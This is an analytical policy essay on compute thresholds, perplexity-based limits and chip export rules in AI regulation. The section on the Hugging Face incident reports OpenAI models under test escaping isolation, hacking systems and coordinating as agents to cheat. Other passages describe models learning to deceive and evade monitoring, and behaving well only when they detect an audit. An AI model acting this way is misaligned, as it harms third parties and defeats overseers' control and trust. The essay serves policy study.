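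Other estimates are similar but not independent. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times more inference is worth 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pretraining. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats a rule of thumb that each technique saves about one order of magnitude. All three sources draw on the same 2023 study by Villalobos and David Atkinson.

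*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports newer data. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the post gives 1.4.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the cost to a developer that wants the performance of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP but trains with only 10^24. The test has 198 questions, and the token counts are plausible as totals for the whole test. The other assumptions are the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, two operations per parameter for each answer token, and Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

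| | Trained with 10^25 FLOP | Trained with 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training bill | $7 million | $0.7 million |
| Parameters | 290 billion | 91 billion |
| Tokens per answer | 560 | 8,100 |
| Operations per answer | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| Chip cost per answer | 0.02 cents | 0.10 cents |

The smaller model needs 14 times the tokens per answer but less than five times the compute, because each token takes less compute. The developer saves $6.3 million on training and pays about 0.08 cents more per answer, so it saves money overall until the model has answered nearly 8 billion questions. Chips usually run less efficiently when answering questions than when training. If that makes each operation cost ten times as much, the break-even point is still about 800 million answers. A popular chatbot would give that many answers, but an internal tool or a model run by a small criminal group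 would not.

Larger substitutions cost much more. A 560-token answer from the smaller model costs about 0.007 cents, so using 100 to 1,000 times the compute costs 0.7 to 7 cents. By the rule of thumb, that should give roughly the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1 million times the compute costs about $7 to $70 an answer. That is too expensive for a chatbot, but someone who needs a single working program might pay it.

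This route has limits. Ruiloba Portilla finds that returns diminish in every period studied, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. OpenAI released the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained five times as much from each extra token. This seems to conflict with the claim that inference substitutes especially well in coding, probably because the earlier figures came from repeated attempts, while the newer ones measure longer reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the post on a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute whose proposed treaty relies on compute thresholds. The post's comparison also pools models of different ages, so some of the differences reflect better methods.

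Pistillo and Villalobos would close the gap by converting unusually high inference compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. Their own example shows how difficult this would be. They describe an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three orders of magnitude when it is four, and 10^11 is roughly what a model of that size uses for one token, not one request. A law would have to define a normal amount of compute for every kind of request before anyone could measure the excess. The user or the company running the model can also change the amount at any time, and if the model is downloadable, the developer never sees how much they use.

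*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that commercial technology exists for fifteen. None is adequate against a company or agency with a state's resources, and most depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Regulators could more easily follow Ruiloba Portilla's advice to account for the capability that inference can add when they choose the training threshold. In practice that means a lower threshold, which covers more harmless models.

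Inference can also feed back into training when a model reasons at length and its successor trains on the results. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects on governance depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or to train better models in the laboratory. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data would cover the computation that generates this training data, but the state laws have no equivalent.

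### Has any developer done this on purpose?

Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do, but neither they nor Epoch AI name a developer that has done it to avoid a threshold. Their case for deliberate avoidance rests only on incentives and technical possibility.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Until August 2026 the Commission could not fine anyone, and at the end of 2024 no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP, so developers had little to avoid. The techniques also have ordinary commercial uses. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and Epoch AI says developers generally do this because small models are cheaper and faster. If gaming means doing something the developer would not have done without the rule, most distillation is not gaming.

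The little evidence that exists suggests that avoidance is not widespread in Europe. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP, which would be surprising if many developers were keeping their training runs just below that threshold. But the report doesn't rule out cases where a company planned a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and trimmed it to stay under.

Better evidence of avoidance would be a cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP that appeared after the Act, with no similar cluster at, say, 2 × 10^25, or internal records showing that a developer changed its plans because of the rule. The Commission would struggle to see such a cluster because providers only have to report their compute when they cross the threshold. Unless it requests records from developers below the threshold, it gets figures only from those that didn't avoid the rule.

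## How algorithmic progress wears down a fixed compute threshold

Much of the drift in a compute threshold comes from better training methods. If they divide the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g each year, a capability that once took C operations will take, after t years,

C(t) = C / g^t.

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for a tenfold fall |
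|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for the capability falls in three years from the American threshold to well below the European one. At Heim and Koessler's price for rented chips, the cost of training falls over the same period from $70 million to $2.6 million if g is 3, and to $70,000 if g is 10, not counting any fall in chip prices.

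Published estimates cover nearly all of this range. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the research institute MIRI on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts them at 3 to 60 a year. The choice of g matters a great deal because it is raised to the power of t. After three years, the result is 8,000 times larger if g is 60 than if it is 3.

### How researchers estimate g

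The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Anson Ho and others (2024). They collected more than 200 test results showing how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from standard collections. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the passage of time, which let later models reach the same error with less compute. The compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This makes the yearly g 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

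That estimate ends in 2023 and covers only text prediction, so it misses most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured progress on tasks instead. This is hard because any one benchmark is useful only briefly. Weak models all score near zero on it, and a few years later strong ones all score near 100%.

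Their solution was to link about 40 benchmarks together. They gave each of about 200 models a capability, c, and each benchmark a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which in its usual form is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores about 50% on it. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

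On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues used data on training compute to separate the gains from larger runs from those due to better software. They concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, slightly faster than the top of the 2024 interval. If the largest runs also grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler report, the combined effect is equivalent to a 24-fold annual increase in compute. Better software accounts for a little over half of that increase on a log scale (ln 6 / ln 24 ≈ 0.56).

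The sixfold figure has weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes methods look better than they are. Larger runs and better methods also arrived in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. And leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. If those estimates are too high for recent models, the calculation attributes to larger runs some gains that came from better methods, and the true g is higher than six.

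The figure of 60 at the top of the range comes from Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, who in 2025 measured "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. The result depends heavily on which models a researcher compares. Llama 3 8B, released about seven months after Falcon 180B, beat it with about a fifth of the compute. That pair alone implies a gain of about 15-fold a year, but much of it reflects how inefficient Falcon was. Later models may also have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so part of the apparent saving may be compute used to train those stronger models.

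Catch-up is still the kind of progress a threshold has to withstand. A regulator wants to know the smallest run that can now produce a worrying model, and it makes no difference to the public whether the developer saved compute through a new architecture or distillation. So the high estimates are relevant, but nobody should extend them over several years. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, then within three years a single A100 chip could do the work of a 10^26 FLOP run in about two and a half weeks at top speed.

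There is also evidence that g depends on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models. The 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over that period, but their experiments and a literature survey could explain less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the rest came from methods that help large runs more than small ones, especially the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Progress for small models has therefore been slower than a single value of g suggests.

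A factor of six a year seems the best single estimate of algorithmic progress for models near the frontier, because it is recent, covers the later stages of training and uses many benchmarks. Three is a reasonable lower estimate. A cautious regulator might also plan for ten, since distillation takes little compute and progress could speed up further as AI systems take over more of the research.

### More ordinary models over the line

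Falling computing costs, by contrast, bring more training runs over a fixed threshold. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, a 10^26 FLOP run that costs $70 million today will cost about $26 million in three years. Budgets are rising too. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, today's largest run will be one sixty-fourth the size of the largest in three years.

In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning predicted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected more models to cross each threshold every year than the year before. Epoch AI, also in 2025, projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

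The forecasts for 10^25 look sound so far. Epoch AI had found more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025, and Bertuzzi reported that tens more were likely to pass it in 2026, which fits the predicted growth. The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to check because American developers don't have to publish how much compute they use. The most informative disclosure to date suggests that outsiders have overcounted the models above 10^26.

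### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP. He said these included some that had advanced the frontier of capability, and that many had used considerably less. Forum users discussed the statement the next day in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), where one reported that McCandlish had later confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

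The statement gives no figures for individual models and no full accounting method. It leaves open, for example, whether Anthropic counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, as the European Commission requires when the data stay private. The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

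It still surprised people who follow these numbers closely. Nesov had estimated that the original training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations on some 50,000 H100 chips, and now guesses half as many chips. Overestimates like this would make an estimate of g too low.

Under California's law, Anthropic could have released several of 2026's most capable models without owing a transparency report on them. The company itself probably remains covered, because one training run above 10^26 is enough. A rival that reached the same capability without ever making such a run would have no duties under the law.

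Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its runs small to avoid regulation. Smaller models are cheaper to train and serve, and a company short of chips has good reason to want them. Its other models probably made it subject to the law anyway, so it had little to gain from keeping these runs under the threshold.

Forum users disagreed about how much the news matters for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing sites. backslashN feared that unmonitored sites might already be big enough to be dangerous. Nesov replied that this depends on where dangerous capabilities begin. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three (both figures are guesses), matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

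### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in the summer of 2026 had already shown that California's law could miss a serious event. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems, taking more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later, according to KQED, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

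OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. Copies of the models, working as separate agents, coordinated through a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

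The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant the compute threshold or how serious an incident must be. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says only that the incident fell outside the existing rules.

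The main reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, in the text that AGORA reproduces. Loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a California State Assembly bill analysis describes such a risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face hack did neither, as far as anyone has reported.

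The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models subverted controls during a test of hacking rather than of deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this category applies. That may be why LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report under the California, New York or Illinois law.

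Governor Newsom commissioned a review of California's law in September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) listed four possible changes for the review to consider, none of which concerned the 10^26 threshold. One would fill a gap in the definition of a critical safety incident by widening it to cover loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported. The resulting recommendations, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include broader incident reporting and state-set baseline standards for all AI companies.

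So the incident definition is enough to explain why SB 53 did not cover the hack. It is unclear whether the compute threshold would also have excluded it, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. OpenAI's status as a large frontier developer doesn't settle this, because the reportable events concern frontier models and such a company can also own models below the threshold.

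In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) compares SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, who thinks Newsom was wrong to veto it. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, along with a cost test, but its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so it might have covered the hack with the same compute threshold.

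The order of the repairs therefore matters. If California widens the definition but keeps the 10^26 threshold, it will hear about a similar breakout only if the model involved used more compute than most of the Claude models released in 2026. The state can still act against a company in other ways. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled the public about the safety of its products. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and this one came after OpenAI itself had disclosed the incident.

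### Revising the number

LawAI, commenting on a draft of *The California Report*, called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy." It expects thresholds to go wrong by default and says they may cover too much and too little at once. If they do both, raising or lowering the threshold to correct one error makes the other worse.

California's threshold is slow to revise because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definitions, but amendments removed that power. A recommendation made in January 2027 would ordinarily become law that autumn and take effect in January 2028. If g is 6, the new threshold would be six times too high on the day it took effect and 36 times too high a year later.

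The legislature may move faster this time. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the review, and that Newsom wants agencies to begin the administrative work before the bills pass.

A law could instead lower the threshold automatically each year, but legislators would have to choose g in advance. If they chose 3 and the true figure was 6, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years, and if they chose 6 when it was 3, eight times too low. New measurements could be used to correct the schedule. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, soon enough to prompt an early review.

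Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This matches the European threshold, so many of these companies already have to do the calculation, and it would probably cover most of the Claude models that McCandlish described. Limiting the rule to large developers would exempt small companies, including any that builds a dangerous model for a few million dollars. Anthropic and its biggest rivals already have staff to handle such rules, so complying would cost them relatively little.

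A tenfold cut in the threshold also offsets only about two years of algorithmic progress if g is 3, or 15 months if it is 6. A capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden's order introduced that threshold, would take about 3 × 10^24 now if g has been 3, or 3 × 10^23 if it has been 6. A tenfold cut would therefore already be too small to restore the threshold's original meaning. It would have to be set well below 10^25, and at 3 × 10^23 it would cover a large number of ordinary models.

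It may not be worth lowering the threshold to cover the level of capability it was originally meant to cover. No known model had been trained with 10^26 operations in 2023, so the drafters were guessing what such a model could do. The regulator should leave the threshold where it is if models that capable have since proved harmless, but has to lower it if they can help someone build a weapon, no matter how many developers that brings in.

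Another remedy is to set the threshold relative to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning predicted that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a small agency could manage. Similarly, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the department to recommend definitions that keep the law focused on models and developers "at the frontier".

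Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run solves the problem of ordinary models crossing it, but makes erosion worse, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. The largest runs grow fourfold a year, and with g at 6 the compute needed falls sixfold, so the ratio between the threshold and the compute needed grows 24-fold each year. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that, 1.5 × 10^26, would exclude every model that McCandlish placed below 10^26, including those at the frontier of capability.

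Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run would also remove the main practical advantage of using compute. A developer could no longer be sure before training whether the rule would apply, because a rival might complete a larger run in the meantime. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. An agency could reduce these problems by publishing a fixed figure once a year, but the threshold would then need regular revision again.

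Lowering a cap also adds to the work of enforcing it. Barnett considers a regime that bans training above a set amount of compute and keeps all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. As methods improve, inspectors have to lower the cap and monitor smaller and smaller sites. One A100 running at top speed for a year performs about 10^22 operations. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within reach of that chip in a little over eight years if g is 3, five if it is 6, and four if it is 10. Gundlach's findings suggest that progress would slow as training runs shrink, so it would probably take longer than this, but the compute needed would still fall.

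Barnett therefore argues that a government wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would have to restrict some research as well as chips. Inspectors would need to track the people capable of advancing the field and interview them about their work, which is far more intrusive than counting processors. Tracking people would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because a published method, unlike a data centre, cannot be shut down.

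## Limits on pretraining loss

A compute threshold weakens over time because better methods lower the compute needed for a given capability. A limit on pretraining loss would avoid part of this problem, because better pretraining methods lower the loss too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit on 22 November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and gives OpenAI's figures for the first time.

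*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal that developers commit not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Developers would raise these limits in steps as they reached each milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

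Pachocki uses the losses of OpenAI's models as reference points. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, the level of GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

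There may be little time to decide. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. At the faster pace, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's window in about two and a half months and pass through it in four. At the older pace, reaching the window would have taken about 17 months.

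On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

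### What loss has over compute

If a developer pretrains an equally good model with half the compute, the compute figure halves but the loss stays the same. Cleaner data, a better architecture or growing a model from a smaller one can each get a developer under a compute limit, but any of these that improves text prediction also brings the developer closer to a loss limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts this, though he opposes relying on loss alone. The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models fell faster in 2026 than before, even though most of that year's Claude models used no more than 10^26 FLOP.

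机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, lists Pachocki's other reasons. Loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it takes longer to reach a ceiling than ordinary benchmarks. It can also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

The timing of a loss limit is less convenient than that of a compute limit, but developers track loss throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run as the loss approached the limit.

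### Why companies' figures don't compare

To measure loss, a developer gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50%, that token costs −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The loss is the average over all T tokens in the text:

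loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token, given the text before it).

A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki's window lies around this value, but the value has no special significance because it depends on how the developer divides the text into tokens.

As Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains, a text's total cost measures how far the model could compress it. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, at a total cost of 1,000 nats each, but their developers divide it differently:

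| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the text | 1,000 nats | 1,000 nats |
| Number of tokens | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Loss per character, if the text has 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The difference of 0.23 per token is as large as OpenAI's progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, though neither model here is better.

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic at a lower level of capability. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and the last row of the table shows one way to do it. OpenAI's own figures may need the same adjustment. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes a concern that they don't correct for the company's switch to a new way of splitting text into tokens with GPT-4o.

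The companies also test on different texts. OpenAI uses its own internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). The losses of Anthropic's released models run from 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023) to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. On OpenAI's scale, Claude 1 would be far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is absurd. Differences in token counts alone are unlikely to explain this. Fable 5.2 and Astra have broadly similar ability, and Anthropic would have to use more than three times as many tokens for the same text to account for the gap between their losses.

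A shared test could fix both problems. An independent body could hold a secret collection of recent text, run every company's pretrained model on it and report the loss per character. The text should be secret because a developer that knew what was in it could leave similar material out of training to keep its loss above the limit. It should also be large and varied. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, according to thezvi, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which makes them look better on a code-only test.

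The type of text may matter less than Ord fears. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, adjusted for differences in tokens, and found much the same main result with each.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The figures below, as reported by 机器之心, compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

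| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Anthropic calculated the scores and has a commercial interest in the outcome, but independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the original index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed during those years. When it started falling quickly in 2026, the rise in capability scores did not speed up to the same extent, according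 to 机器之心's summary of METR's analysis.

Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. So 52% of the usual pace would continue under a loss limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

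If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Some of the open models may have learned from the outputs of stronger closed ones, and a cap might shrink that source of improvement.

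The estimate also shows that a fixed limit on loss would allow more capable models each year, even if every company measured honestly. These gains would come from training after pretraining rather than from better pretraining. Kaplan's objection therefore holds for a limit on loss alone, but a rule that halved the pace of progress would still be a strong one.

Loss also seems to track capability more closely in 2026 than in Kaplan's examples. Among the Anthropic models from Fable 5 onwards for which 机器之心 gives both figures, lower loss almost always goes with a higher score. The exception is an unreleased model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

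### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its capability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that can never produce the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but the model could otherwise be extremely capable.

A milder trick would be enough to avoid a limit. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and its developer makes it always reserve 5% of its probability for a token that never appears. The probability of every real token falls to 95% of what it was, so the loss rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to 0.74. That is well above Pachocki's window, but the model still ranks the real tokens in the same order, and a little more training could remove the handicap.

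An inspector with access to the model's probabilities would easily catch that. The methods that 机器之心 attributes to Kaplan are harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering. Developers usually lower the loss near the end of pretraining by making progressively smaller adjustments to the parameters, and a company could cut this phase short. It could also add other training goals alongside next-token prediction, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once. Or it could neglect differences in format between the test text and the training data. All of these can raise the measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning.

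Customers pay for useful answers and never see the loss, so a company gives up very little by raising it. A developer that trims compute to stay under a threshold at least ends up with a slightly weaker model. Kaplan argues that lowering a broad capability score is a bigger sacrifice, since the company must either sell a worse product or lie about it.

When a commenter called perplexity very easy to game, Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he agreed that a company could trivially sabotage its score on a known dataset.

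His view seems right if outsiders can inspect the training process. Developers can predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones, so an inspector could ask why a model had done worse than forecast. This check would fail if the company used the same altered method in its small runs. The inspector would then have to judge whether the company had a good technical reason for the change. If companies only report their own figures, Kaplan's objection is very hard to answer.

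### Which stage is riskier

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards a more dangerous way of building models. They could take a smaller pretrained model and apply much more reinforcement learning, or move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not count towards the limit.

He worries that reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including cheating that the designers failed to rule out. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and flawed ones contributed to some recent misbehaviour by its models. A Chinese commentary, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), cites an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

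Kaplan also compares four models that went through the same later training. Those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's automated audit, where a lower score means less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it only weakly supports his claim. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because it detected the audit. More importantly, the comparison varies pretraining while keeping later training roughly the same. To test the objection, Anthropic would have to build two equally capable models, one with more pretraining and one with more reinforcement learning, and audit both.

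There is also evidence that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve along with the models they watch. He may be right, but Pachocki's milestone is meant to make companies demonstrate this before they go further.

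A loss limit would therefore plausibly push companies to shift work into reinforcement learning, but it is still unclear whether this would make models more dangerous.

### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track other measures. According to 机器之心, these are a capability index applied once all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how much of that work people still oversee.

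Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test models before release, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Kaplan also supports a waiting period proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for research into more capable AI, which would give evaluators time to test it.

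These measures cover more of what people worry about, but a capability index gives a result only after the training that a limit might have prevented. Kaplan's argument that a company would hurt its own product by lowering its score is weaker for models the company never sells. A company could give evaluators a poorly configured version of an internal model while its own researchers used the full one, so the scheme depends heavily on the access evaluators get.

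A limit on finished models also does little to stop research into better methods. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the time under a loss limit finding better ways to train. When the limit rose, they could apply all those improvements at once, and capability might jump.

Kaplan and Pachocki are closer than this exchange suggests, because Pachocki's proposal already includes "other measurements", as Kaplan acknowledges. But Pachocki doesn't name them in the central paragraph or explain there how to combine them with loss. The combination matters, as it does in laws with several triggers. Suppose the limits were a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 140. GPT-4.5 would cross only the loss limit, and o3 only the capability limit. The rule would block both models if crossing either limit were enough, but allow both if a model had to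 cross both limits.

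## Chip export limits and the chips designed to meet them

The first American limit on AI chips applied only to chips that crossed two lines at once, so Nvidia got out of it by going back under one of them. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to China, and it would normally refuse one. The rule covered a chip if

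- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handled, came to 4,800 or more, and
- its links to other chips could carry 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more.

Nvidia's A100 only just met both tests. Its 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second gave it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. The second test covered traffic to and from chips "other than volatile memories" (quoted in ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022), so the speed at which a chip read its own memory didn't count.

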